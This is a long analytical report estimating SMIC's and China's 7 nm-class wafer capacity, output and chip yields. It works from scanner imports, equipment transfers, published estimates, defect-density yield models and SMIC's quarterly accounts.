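In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC's neighbouring SN1 and SN2 plants in Shanghai had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers per month at 14 nm and below. CSIS put SMIC's actual 7 nm production at about 20,000 wafers per month. Production was held back by a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. Multi-patterning makes such a shortage more likely, because the sidewall technique replaces some exposures with extra deposition and etching steps.

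The 85,000 figure depends on what SMIC makes. If all 85,000 wafers were 7 nm-class and needed 34 exposures each, SMIC would have about 21 scanners by the formula above. If half were 14 nm wafers needing 12 exposures each (an assumption), 14 scanners would be enough, but they could make only about 58,000 wafers per month if all were 7 nm. CSIS also gives 85,000 as the combined maximum that SMIC had announced for the two plants. SMIC may have bought enough scanners to fill the plants, or the sources may have been repeating the public plan, in which case the scanner figure isn't independent evidence.

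SMIC described a similar mismatch between machines in early 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, telling investors that the company had bought some key equipment early, without the supporting equipment, and might not be able to form production lines with it that year. Zhao didn't say which kinds of chip the equipment was for. If the lines were delayed, an analyst who added those machines to SMIC's capacity when they arrived would have been at least a year early.

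### Why imports give only a ceiling

The most serious weakness in import-based estimates is that old and new production lines use the same scanners. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, chipmakers use that model for both advanced and mature generations. Patel and colleagues say that scanners of the NXT:1980 series are fully capable of 7 nm-class work, and that exporters may ship them to China and even to certain SMIC plants. Analysts therefore can't tell from a customs entry alone which kind of line such a machine will serve.

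If a 28 nm wafer needs six immersion exposures (again an assumption), one scanner can support about 23,000 wafers per month at 28 nm, but only about 4,100 at 7 nm. A country with 100 such scanners could in principle expose more than 400,000 wafers per month at 7 nm-class nodes, several times any published estimate for China. The true figure could be anywhere below that, depending on how many scanners its foundries use for older chips and whether they have the other machines they need.

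Stockpiling further weakens the link between imports and production. According to CSIS, SMIC bought lithography machines in anticipation of the 2023 Dutch controls. Patel and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which the United States announces controls, Japan and the Netherlands follow six months later or never, and Chinese companies use the gap to rush-order years' worth of equipment. If a foundry imports 12 scanners in one year but installs four each year, an analyst who assumes all 12 start working on arrival will estimate its capacity at 49,000 wafers per month when it is 16,000. Two years later, the foundry's capacity will have tripled, even if it has imported no more scanners.

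Spare parts matter because the formula is accurate only if the machines keep running. ASML sells the NXT:1980Di with a maintenance scheduler and a service package. If a shortage of parts or engineers cut availability from 97% to 80%, the ten scanners in the example would support about 34,000 wafers per month instead of 41,000. In a severe shortage, a foundry might strip some machines to repair others, and import counts would then overstate the number in use.

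Chinese-made tools cause the opposite error, because they never pass through customs. Lin (2026), an analyst at the broker Bernstein, finds that before 2025 Chinese toolmakers gained ground mainly in advanced logic and flash memory, where the need was most urgent. Foreign components can help these toolmakers, and Patel and colleagues expect the companies that make components for Western toolmakers, such as Switzerland's VAT Group, to keep selling to China. Customs would record only the parts, not the complete machines built with them.

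Lithography is the main exception. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts the limit of Chinese lithography machines at about the 28 nm generation, so 7 nm-class lines still need foreign scanners. The output ceiling based on scanners is therefore fairly reliable, but it is much too high to be a good estimate of actual output. A ceiling based on etching and deposition tools would be closer, because those tools were the bottleneck. However, Chinese substitutes make it increasingly unreliable.

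### Equipment that changed hands

A ceiling on SMIC's capacity also has to include machines that other Chinese companies bought. According to CSIS's industry sources, stockpiled American equipment moved to SMIC's SN2 plant from the chip companies SiEn and Pensun and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would use the machines only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, and had denied any link to Huawei. Exporters could often sell such equipment without a licence because the rules restricted particular buyers and uses rather than all sales to China.

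SiEn and Pensun had too few customers to use all the equipment they had bought. One source described their strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". The companies negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. CSIS's sources believed that by then all the desired equipment was either running at SN2 or waiting there to be installed.

This account is more specific than the rumours of diverted machines that CSIS considered in 2023. It names companies, types of equipment and dates, and explains why the sellers had machines to spare. But it relies on anonymous sources and would be hard to confirm from public records. SiEn is in Qingdao and Pensun in Shenzhen, so provincial import data would have placed their machines hundreds of kilometres from Shanghai. Patel and colleagues mention that more than $30 billion of imported equipment may have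 been diverted within China, but they don't trace it to particular factories.

The transfer greatly affects capacity estimates because it supplied the kinds of machine that SMIC lacked. An analyst who looked only at SMIC's own purchases would have expected 7 nm production to stay near 20,000 wafers per month. CSIS's sources said SMIC was now aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025 and that the size of the building had become the limit. SMIC had planned to split its 85,000 wafers evenly between the two plants, which would give SN2 only about 42,500. CSIS could not tell whether SMIC would also use SN1 for 7 nm or had found a way to fit more into SN2.

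SMIC may also have advanced production outside SN2. CSIS calls SN2 the only active 7 nm line in China, but Tom's Hardware, citing SemiAnalysis, describes SMIC as expanding its advanced production in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. If the Shenzhen and Beijing plants can run 7 nm-class processes, the size of SN2 does not limit SMIC's total advanced capacity.

### The published estimates

Most published estimates come from people in the industry or from models of SMIC's factories, and differences in their wording change what they mean. In August 2025, TrendForce (2025) relayed a *Financial Times* report that SMIC planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, but TrendForce's summary did not include a starting figure. In September, Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates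 conservative.

The Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* gave a much lower figure in February 2026. According to TrendForce's summary, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at these levels and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Some of *Nikkei*'s sources mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030, which TrendForce describes as capacity and Tom's Hardware as output.

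| Date | Source | Wafers per month | Covers | Capacity or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | CSIS, industry sources | about 20,000 | SMIC, 7 nm | Output |
| Early 2025 | CSIS, industry sources | 50,000 by end of 2025 | SMIC, 7 nm | Target, probably capacity |
| August 2025 | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources, via TrendForce | double in 2026 | SMIC, 7 nm | Planned capacity |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues, own model | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC, 7 nm and below | Capacity |
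| February 2026 | *Nikkei*, unnamed sources, via TrendForce | under 20,000; aim of 100,000 in one to two years | China, 7 nm and 5 nm levels | Output |
| Early 2026 | UBS, industry discussions, via Tom's Hardware | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by end of 2027 | China, 22/28 nm and below | Capacity, or capacity added |

The investment bank UBS's figures for advanced chip capacity in China are the easiest to misread, because they may be annual additions rather than totals. The quoted note refers to the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs, and reading the figures as additions better fits UBS's other number, the target for the end of 2027. Additions of 30,000–50,000 in 2025 and 50,000–60,000 in 2026, with another 50,000–60,000 assumed for 2027, would total 130,000–170,000, which is close to that target. If the figures are totals,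 China would have to almost triple its capacity in 2027 alone. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity at 22/28 nm and below, and infers that SMIC's 7 nm lines must make considerably fewer wafers. The UBS note does not imply such a low figure for SMIC if it describes annual additions.

The sharpest conflict is between SemiAnalysis's estimate of 45,000 for capacity at the end of 2025 and *Nikkei*'s figure of under 20,000 for output two months later. The difference between capacity and output can't explain much of this gap if SMIC's advanced lines are as busy as its others, because at the company-wide utilisation of 93.7% that James gives, a capacity of 45,000 would produce about 42,000. A shortage of customers is unlikely to have left lines idle, since Liang and Li describe fifteen chip firms competing for them.

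Timing could explain more of the difference between the two accounts. Suppose capacity rose steadily from 20,000 to 45,000 wafers per month during 2025 and each wafer took three months to process. Average output for the year would then be about 27,000 wafers per month, or 25,000 at 93.7% utilisation. That is fairly close to *Nikkei*'s figure if its sources meant a 2025 average, but if they meant February 2026, the same assumptions give about 40,000, twice what *Nikkei* reported.

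Three explanations remain. SMIC may have had machines installed but not yet working as complete lines, which would fit Zhao's remarks. *Nikkei*'s sources may have been repeating an old number, since CSIS had reported the same 20,000 a year earlier. Or SemiAnalysis's estimate may have been too high. Public evidence is not enough to tell which is right, so a careful estimate for the end of 2025 should range from just under 20,000 to about 50,000 wafers per month.

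Evidence from later in 2026 suggests growth but doesn't narrow that range. In May, Morgan Stanley attributed SMIC's strong forecasts partly to "robust expansion in advanced-node capacity", according to AASTOCKS, a financial news service. *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, 2026) considers a scenario in which foundries like SMIC double their capacity. In August, *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* (Yu, 2026) described China's capacity expansion as near-frenzied. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) reported a forecast that China would be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035, but converting that share into wafers would also require a forecast of Chinese demand.

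SMIC publishes its total capacity, which AnySilicon, an industry website, gives as 1.097 million wafers per month in the second quarter of 2026, counted as if every wafer were 200 mm across. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area, so 20,000 of them per month would make up about 4% of the total and 45,000 about 9%. SMIC added roughly 8,000 wafers per month of 300 mm capacity that quarter. If all of that were 7 nm-class and the pace continued, advanced capacity would grow by 32,000 wafers per month in a year. But the addition might equally have been for older chips, because the published total does not separate them from advanced ones.

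### Factories outside SMIC

An estimate of SMIC's output used to be nearly the same as an estimate for China, but that is becoming less true. The *Financial Times* report of August 2025 also described three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips, one due to start production by the end of that year and two in 2026. At full capacity, together they could exceed the output of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these plants, although in September 2025 SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

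The plants may be behind schedule. According to TrendForce's summary, *Nikkei* reported in February 2026 that several Huawei-linked companies in southern China were still preparing to make advanced chips. One of them, PengXinWei, had become a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao Technologies, was aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. A pilot line may start only a few hundred wafers per month, so neither description implies large output in 2025, though both companies could matter much more in 2027.

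Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers per month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by heise. Huawei reportedly helped, and the Chinese AI chip designer Biren plans to use the line. Hua Hong probably relies on older ASML scanners, according to heise, so an analyst who assigned every suitable scanner in China to SMIC would wrongly count Hua Hong's machines as SMIC's.

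If SMIC had capacity for 60,000 wafers per month at the end of 2026 and Hua Hong for 5,000, an estimate of SMIC alone would miss about 8% of the total. If the Huawei-linked plants also reached 30,000, it would miss 37%. Adding the factories together could count the same equipment twice, since machines that Pensun and Huawei's Dongguan plant imported may now be at SN2. To avoid that, an estimator would need to know where each machine is now as well as who imported it. Under an agreement that covered only SMIC, SMIC could declare its output accurately while a Huawei plant made undeclared chips.

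## Estimating yield on phone chips and large AI chips

Outsiders disagree about SMIC's yield, so even an exact count of its wafers would leave the number of working AI chips uncertain by a factor of about two. Published yields for its 7 nm-class processes range from about 20% to 70%. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because large dies fail much more often than small ones and many reports don't say which chip they mean.

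### From defects to yield

Engineers measure how clean a process is by its defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre of wafer. If defects land at random and independently of one another, the share of dies that escape them all is

**yield = exp(−area × defect density)**

In the Poisson model, a die with twice the area of another is like two of the smaller dies side by side that both have to work, so a process that yields 50% on the smaller die yields 25% on the larger one.

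Analysts largely agree on gross dies per wafer. For the Ascend 910B's 665.61 mm² die, CSIS estimates about 80, which matches the result of the earlier formula. The investment bank Morgan Stanley uses 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

A source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies are fully functional, a yield of 20%. Turning the formula round gives the defect density:

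defect density = −ln(0.20) ÷ 6.6561 cm² ≈ 0.24 per cm²

The table applies that density to two smaller dies, using the earlier approximation for gross dies per wafer.

| Die | Area | Gross dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 459 | 72% | 330 |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 mm² | 143 | 38% | 54 |
| Ascend 910B logic die | 665.61 mm² | 80 | 20% | 16 |

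Epoch AI works in the other direction, starting from an assumed 70% yield on the 137 mm² Kirin 9020. This implies 0.26 defects per cm², from which Epoch calculates that an 800 mm² die would yield 12%. At the same defect density, the 910B's die would yield 18%. Two analysts could therefore report SMIC yields of 70% and about 20% for the same production line in the same month, and both could be right.

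CSIS also gives two yields for TSMC that allow a rough check of the model. In 2020, about 41.5% of the dies for Nvidia's first 7 nm AI chip were free of defects, and Apple's A12 phone processor yielded more than 90% at roughly the same defect density. For Nvidia's 826 mm² die, that yield implies about 0.11 defects per cm². At that density, the model gives a yield of 92% for the 83 mm² A12, in line with the reported figure. On these numbers, SMIC's process has a little over twice the defect density that TSMC's had in 2020.

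### When defects cluster

Real defects tend to clump. A scratch or a patch of residue can damage several neighbouring spots at once, and wafers are often worse near the rim. For a given number of defects, clumping improves yield, because a second defect on a dead die does no further harm. The usual correction is the negative binomial model, which adds a clustering parameter, α:

yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)

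A small α means heavy clumping, and a very large α gives the Poisson model. Engineers often assume a value of around 2. The table shows how the choice of α changes the yield conversion from one die size to another.

| Known yield | Die to be estimated | Poisson | α = 2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on the 910B | 137 mm² phone chip | 72% | 64% | 55% |
| 20% on the 910B | 400 mm² die | 38% | 33% | 29% |
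| 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip | 910B | 18% | 26% | 32% |
| 70% on a 137 mm² phone chip | 800 mm² die | 12% | 22% | 29% |

Extrapolating yield from a large die to a small one is safer than the reverse. The three models' estimates for the phone chip differ by a factor of 1.3 when extrapolated from the 910B, while their estimates for the 910B differ by a factor of 1.8 when extrapolated from the phone chip. Epoch AI's 12% is an illustration of the Poisson model, and it would be nearly twice as high with moderate clustering of defects.

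CSIS estimates SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone chips at 50–70%, just below the Poisson model's 72% and consistent with both clustered versions. That hints at some clustering, but the range is too wide to tell how much.

### Where the published figures come from

The 20% yield figure for Ascend dies has appeared at least four times. In mid-2024, the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz reported that four out of five 910Bs were defective, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*. That November, one source "briefed on the results" told Reuters that the 910C's yield was about 20%, according to Potkin's *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*. The *Financial Times* reported the figure in February 2025 as the yield a year earlier, and CSIS reported it in March as the current yield. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether these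 reports are independent or repeat a single number.

Potkin's sources also put the 910B's yield at about 50%, which is hard to reconcile with 20% for the 910C, because the 910C contains two 910B dies. Pairing dies without testing them could explain the difference, though plants normally test them first. If 50% of dies worked, 25% of untested pairs would work, and packaging losses would bring that closer to 20%. The 50% figure may instead include dies with some parts switched off. If it counted only perfect dies, SMIC would have matched TSMC's 2020 defect density, and hardly any other evidence suggests that.

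The *Financial Times* story of February 2025 is the main challenge to the 20% figure. The story, as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*, cites two people with knowledge of the matter who said Huawei had raised the yield on its latest AI chips to "close to 40 per cent". DIGITIMES adds that the higher yield made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources said the story was wrong and that the yield was still 20%.

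The higher figure has some older support. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, relayed hearsay from China that the defect density of N+2 was about 0.14. If the unit is defects per cm², as is usual, that gives a yield of 39% on a 910B die, but it also gives 83% on a Kirin 9020, which is well above every published estimate for Huawei's phone chips.

In 2025, two banks estimated a yield of 30%. According to Wccftech's *Huawei will likely sell over 700,000 units of its Ascend 910 series*, Mizuho's analyst wrote that yields at SMIC "remain fairly low, we estimate ~30%", without naming a product. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) later presented the estimate as the yield of the 910C.

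The other bank was Morgan Stanley, which forecast a 30% yield for the 910B in 2025 and 70% by 2027. Zafar took these numbers from a snippet posted by a social-media user, and the copying introduced an error. The article gives SMIC's expected 2025 revenue from these chips as RMB58.5 million, which would pay for only 1,170 chips at the quoted price of RMB50,000 each. The 2027 forecast is also very optimistic. A 70% yield on a 665.61 mm² die requires about 0.05 defects per cm², half TSMC's level in 2020. The forecast is more plausible if it counts partly disabled dies or refers to a smaller design.

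The most useful estimate for phone chips comes from Krish Sankar, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, quoted in LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* Sankar put SMIC's 7 nm yield at 60–70% in mid-2025, up from below 40% when production for Huawei's phones began in the second half of 2023. He based this on "supply chain checks", a term that doesn't specify what evidence he used. If the figure refers to the Kirin 9020, the Poisson model gives 0.26–0.37 defects per cm² and a yield of 8–18% on a 910B die. That is closer to CSIS's estimate of 20% than to the *Financial Times*' 40%.

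LaPedus also quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who calculated yields for a phone processor and for a medium and a large AI chip. His estimates ranged from 46% to 25% at 7 nm, and from 36% to 15% at 5 nm. Under the Poisson model, a process that yields 46% on a 137 mm² die would yield about 2% on a 910B. Wang presumably assumed heavily clustered defects, smaller AI dies, or losses that don't depend on die size, such as a processing error that ruins a whole wafer. If these size-independent losses are large, shrinking the die helps less than the Poisson model predicts.

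Yield figures that name no product are the least useful, because the defect density they imply depends on the chip's size. Before the Mate 60 Pro went on sale in 2023, Donnie Teng of the Japanese bank Nomura said that the yield of SMIC's 7 nm process was "believed to be quite low, at about 50%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. A 50% yield would imply about 0.65 defects per cm² on the phone's 107 mm² processor, but about 3.6 on MinerVa's 19.3 mm² bitcoin chip, the only SMIC 7 nm-class chip publicly identified at the time.

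In February 2024, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC's 7 nm yield was less than one-third of TSMC's. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* repeats the comparison without saying which chips it covers. If TSMC yields 90% on a phone chip, SMIC would yield 30%. At that defect density, the Poisson model gives one working 910B die for every 22 wafers. With α = 2, SMIC would still get about two per wafer. The comparison makes more sense for large dies, because a third of TSMC's 49% yield on a 910B-sized die is 16%.

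The ratio may have been repeated as a separate estimate. A Chosun Biz article copied to the forum SemiWiki quotes Kiwoom Securities, a Korean broker, as expecting SMIC's 5 nm yield to be under one-third of TSMC's, or around 30%, with prices 50% higher. Both numbers are close to those in the *Financial Times* report, so an estimator shouldn't count them as independent.

### Yield on N+3

Estimates for N+3, which many sources call SMIC's 5 nm process, are fewer and vaguer. Sankar believed in mid-2025 that it was still on a pilot line, with yields below 20%. In December, TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) put N+3 and its successor, N+4, at around 20% and called N+2 China's most stable and highest-yielding advanced process. The highest estimate, 60–70%, comes from an anonymous tipster. According to Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims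 tipster*, another leaker, citing an undisclosed source in China, said that figure was invented.

TrendForce doesn't say which product its 20% yield figure refers to, and the estimated defect density depends heavily on the answer. If 20% is the yield on a 400 mm² Ascend 950 die, N+3 has about 0.40 defects per cm² and would yield 57% on the 140 mm² Kirin 9030. If it is the yield on the Kirin, the defect density is 1.15 per cm², and the Ascend die would yield only 1%.

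Huawei's plans make the second reading look doubtful. Epoch AI cites a report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 units of the Ascend 950PR, one of two versions of the 950, in 2026. These would require 1.5 million working dies. At a 1% yield, SMIC would have to start about 87,000 wafers per month for this chip alone, but SemiAnalysis forecast its entire advanced capacity that year at 60,000 wafers per month. With α = 2, the yield would be 5%, and 18,000 wafers per month would be enough. TrendForce may have meant large dies, N+3's defects may be heavily clustered, or yields may have risen after December 2025.

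Sources from 2026 give no measured yield. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts low yields for large N+3 dies because the process is new and relies on DUV, and concludes that N+3 won't be commercially viable for data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was already making the 950PR in volume by then, and Epoch believes that chip's dies use N+3. High prices or state support could make a chip worth producing even at a yield that TechInsights would consider too low to be commercially viable.

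The table lists the main figures. The last column uses the Poisson model and is blank where the product is unknown.

| Date | Yield | Product | Origin | Definition | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 50% | 7 nm, no product named | Teng, Nomura | None given | |
| September 2023 | none given | N+2 | Hearsay from China, via Patel, Ahmad and Xie | Defect density | 0.14 |
| February 2024 | under one-third of TSMC's | 7 nm, no product named | *Financial Times*, unnamed sources | Good enough to ship | |
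| Mid-2024 | 20% | 910B | Chosun Biz, origin unclear | Disputed translation | 0.24 |
| November 2024 | about 20% | 910C | Reuters, **one anonymous source** | Fully functional | 0.24 |
| November 2024 | about 50% | 910B | Reuters, unnamed sources | Fully functional | 0.10 |
| February 2025 | close to 40% | Latest Ascend chips | *Financial Times*, two anonymous sources | Functional | 0.14 |
| March 2025 | about 20% | 910B | CSIS, **one anonymous source** for the die count | No defect that affects performance | 0.24 |
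| March 2025 | 50–70% | Huawei phone chips | CSIS, origin not stated | None given | 0.26–0.51 |
| May 2025 | about 30% | SMIC, no product named | Mizuho's estimate | None given | |
| June 2025 | 60–70% | 7 nm, apparently phone chips | Sankar, TD Cowen | None given | 0.26–0.37 |
| June 2025 | 46% to 25% | Phone chip to large AI chip | Wang's model | "Wafer yield" | |
| 2025 | 30%, rising to 70% by 2027 | 910B | Morgan Stanley's forecast | Usable chips | 0.18, falling to 0.05 |
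| December 2025 | about 20% | N+3 and N+4, no product named | TrendForce's estimate | None given | |
| 2026 | 70% | Kirin 9020 | Epoch AI's assumption | None given | 0.26 |

### What counts as a working die

AI chips contain many copies of the same core, so a manufacturer can often switch off a faulty core and still sell the chip. CSIS suggests that the *Financial Times*' sources reached 40% by counting dies with disabled cores along with the perfect ones. Tom's Hardware questioned whether the Chosun Biz report also counted such dies as good, because automatic translations differed on whether four-fifths of the dies were useless or only had defects.

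A rough calculation shows that CSIS's explanation could work. At 0.24 defects per cm², 910B dies have 1.6 fatal defects on average. About 20% of dies have none and 32% have exactly one. If cores that can be switched off cover 60% of the die (an assumption), then 60% of the single-defect dies, or 19% of all dies, can still be used. Adding these to the dies with no fatal defects gives a yield of 39%.

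CSIS's 20% and the *Financial Times*' 40% could therefore describe the same wafers. However, the newspaper's sources also said the yield had doubled in a year, which would be a real improvement if they counted partly disabled dies in both years.

Partly disabled dies also matter for an estimate of computing power. CSIS says demand for Huawei's degraded chips is low, but a government short of computing power might still want them. In this example, a foundry that declared only its perfect dies under an agreement on AI chips could leave out nearly half of its usable output.

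Some dies have no broken transistors but still run too slowly or use too much power. Patel, Ahmad and Xie call the share of dies that pass tests for speed and power use "parametric yield", and consider it more important than the defect density they had heard. A manufacturer can raise parametric yield immediately by relaxing the tests, so reported yield can improve without any change in the factory.

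The date of a yield figure also matters. When Reuters reported 20% for the 910C, Huawei had sent out samples but did not plan mass production until early 2025, so the source may have seen results from a few early batches. Yield usually rises as engineers gain experience. If it climbed steadily from 20% to 40% over a year, the average for that year's output would be 30%, and the best batch could be well above 40%. Zafar's article describes Morgan Stanley's 30% as the yield for 2025 in one place and as the yield at the end of the year in another.

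Yield can also stop improving or fall. According to CSIS, a shortage of inspection and measurement tools kept SMIC from improving its yield. *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) describes a trial line where engineers had to replace Chinese machines with foreign ones to get reasonable output. If SMIC has to rely on more Chinese tools as it expands, its newest lines may yield less than its older ones.

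Finally, the yield of a process differs from the yield of a product. Epoch AI calculates that if each of the two dies in a stacked phone processor yields 70% and the plant can't sort them before bonding, only about half of the stacks will work. With two 800 mm² dies, about 1% will work. These calculations exclude bonding failures.

For 910B dies made on N+2 in 2025, a reasonable yield range is 20–40%, or 16 to 32 usable dies per wafer. The lower end is more likely for fully functional dies because it fits the phone-chip estimates better. The upper end is more suitable for estimates that include partly disabled dies.

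### Prices, photographs and die sizes

Prices offer another way to estimate SMIC's yield, though the reports of them also rely partly on anonymous sources. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for its 5 nm and 7 nm processes, citing three people connected to Chinese chip designers, and Reuters later gave a premium of up to 50%. If SMIC charged per working die and had the same wafer costs and profit margin as TSMC, a 50% premium would imply a yield two-thirds of TSMC's. If multi-patterning made each wafer cost 20% more, as Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated for a 5 nm process without EUV, the implied yield would be 80% of TSMC's.

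Neither result fits the same newspaper's statement that SMIC's yield was under one-third of TSMC's, which would imply a price at least three times as high. SMIC may charge by the wafer, so that customers bear the cost of bad dies, or it may sell at a loss with state support. It could also charge more because Huawei has no other supplier. With so many possible explanations, the premium is very weak evidence about yield.

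Profitability is also a poor guide to yield. Potkin wrote that advanced chips need yields above 70% to be commercially viable, but the *Financial Times* reported that Huawei was making money at 40%, and Nvidia built a very profitable business on dies of which only 41.5% were perfect. The yield a company needs to make a profit depends on the selling price and on how many imperfect dies it can sell.

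Patel, Ahmad and Xie argued in 2023 that N+2's yield was good and rejected claims that it was 10%. They cited TechInsights' photographs, in which the fins and wires looked clean and uniform, and reports on Chinese forums suggesting that performance varied little between phones. But every die on sale has already passed its tests, so clean photographs are compatible with either a high yield or a low yield with strict sorting.

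Huawei's designs are better evidence, because Huawei knows the yield and loses money on its mistakes. The Ascend 950's two logic dies are about 40% smaller than the 910C's. N+3 is about 22% denser than N+2, which makes up for only part of the lost area, so the new chip has room for roughly a quarter fewer logic transistors. Epoch AI suspects that yield explains the smaller dies, because many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, whereas it expects the 950 to depend much more on SMIC.

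At 0.24 defects per cm², the smaller die roughly doubles the area of working silicon per wafer, from about 10,600 to 21,700 mm². At TSMC's 2020 defect density, the gain would be about 40%. Huawei would therefore have had some reason to shrink the die even on a process with far fewer defects, and a shortage of fast memory could have made a larger die pointless. The choice also reflects the yield Huawei expected when it designed the chip, probably well before production began. The choice suggests that Huawei considered SMIC's defect density a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether the density was 0.2 or 0.5.

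Huawei's later designs may give a further clue about yield. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's performance targets for 2028 will require larger dies, more dies per package, or both. If Huawei chooses larger dies, it probably expects SMIC's defect density to fall. Packaging many small dies together would suggest that it doesn't expect this.

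## Bounding output with SMIC's accounts and dividing it among customers

SMIC is listed in Hong Kong and Shanghai, so it publishes quarterly accounts. Its totals include any advanced wafers it sells, and these totals limit how many it can have sold. The limit is loose because SMIC does not report its 7 nm-class lines separately. Even an exact wafer count would not give the number of Ascend chips, since the same lines also make Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips.

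### What SMIC reports

The table shows the main figures for the third quarter of 2026 from *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), published by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The last column is based on the layout of the previous quarter's filing, SMIC (2026).

| Item | Third quarter of 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly capacity | 1,116,800 wafers (200 mm equivalent) | Any split by process or wafer size |
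| Utilisation | 97.3% | Figures for individual lines |
| Wafers shipped | 3.03 million (200 mm equivalent) | Any split by process or wafer size |
| Wafer revenue by size | 78.9% from 300 mm wafers | The advanced share |
| Wafer revenue by application | Phones 14.3%, computers and tablets 18.3%, consumer electronics 40.6%, connected devices 7.5%, industry and cars 19.3% | A category for AI chips |
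| Capital spending | $1.09 billion | Which plants |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $1.27 billion | Which machines |
| Profit due to minority shareholders | $223 million | Which subsidiaries |

SMIC used to break down its wafer revenue by process generation too, but its 2026 results do not. SMIC's *Announcement of 2025 Annual Results* (2026) discloses just as little about advanced chips. It lists seven current research projects, none more advanced than 28 nm, although phones with N+3 processors were on sale before the end of 2025.

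SMIC starts depreciating a machine only when it is ready for use, so rising depreciation is weak evidence of expansion. The quarterly charge rose by about $180 million between the first and third quarters of 2026. SMIC writes machinery off over five to ten years, so the increase corresponds to roughly $3.6–7.3 billion of equipment. At the $200–300 million per 1,000 wafers assumed earlier, that would equip 12,000 to 36,000 wafers per month of advanced capacity. But SMIC's published capacity for all processes grew by only 17,000 wafers per month (300 mm equivalent) over the same two quarters, and an unknown part of that was for older chips.

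### A ceiling from revenue

The simplest ceiling assumes that every dollar SMIC earned from 300 mm wafers came from 7 nm-class ones:

most advanced wafers per month = monthly revenue from 300 mm wafers ÷ price per advanced wafer

Phoenix's figures imply wafer revenue of about $3.06 billion in the third quarter. The 300 mm share of that is $2.41 billion, or $804 million per month.

SMIC does not publish the price of a 7 nm-class wafer, so the calculation has to assume one. $10,000 is a round figure within the range commonly quoted for TSMC's 7 nm wafers, and $15,000 adds the 50% premium that the *Financial Times* reported for SMIC. The ceiling is then about 80,000 wafers per month at $10,000 each and 54,000 at $15,000. For the second quarter, when SMIC's total revenue was $3.01 billion, the ceilings are 74,000 and 49,000.

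These ceilings are far too high, because SMIC also makes large numbers of older chips on 300 mm wafers. Its revenue breakdown by application allows a lower one. Phones and computers and tablets, which are two separate categories, together brought in about $1 billion in the quarter. If SMIC counts Huawei's phone processors in the first category and AI chips in the second, that revenue covers at most 33,000 advanced wafers per month at $10,000 each, or 22,000 at $15,000. However, SMIC doesn't say where it counts AI chips, and the consumer electronics category is large enough to include many of them.

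Another approach is to assume a price for SMIC's older wafers and see how much revenue is left to explain. If *W* is the number of wafers shipped in 200 mm equivalents (2.25 per 300 mm wafer), *R* the wafer revenue, *p* the average price of an older wafer in the same units, and *P* the price of an advanced 300 mm wafer, then

advanced wafers = (R − W × p) ÷ (P − 2.25 × p)

The table gives the result per month for the third quarter of 2026.

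| Average price of older wafers (200 mm equivalent) | Advanced wafers at $10,000 | Advanced wafers at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $700 | 37,000 | 23,000 |
| $800 | 26,000 | 16,000 |
| $900 | 14,000 | 8,400 |
| $1,008 | 0 | 0 |

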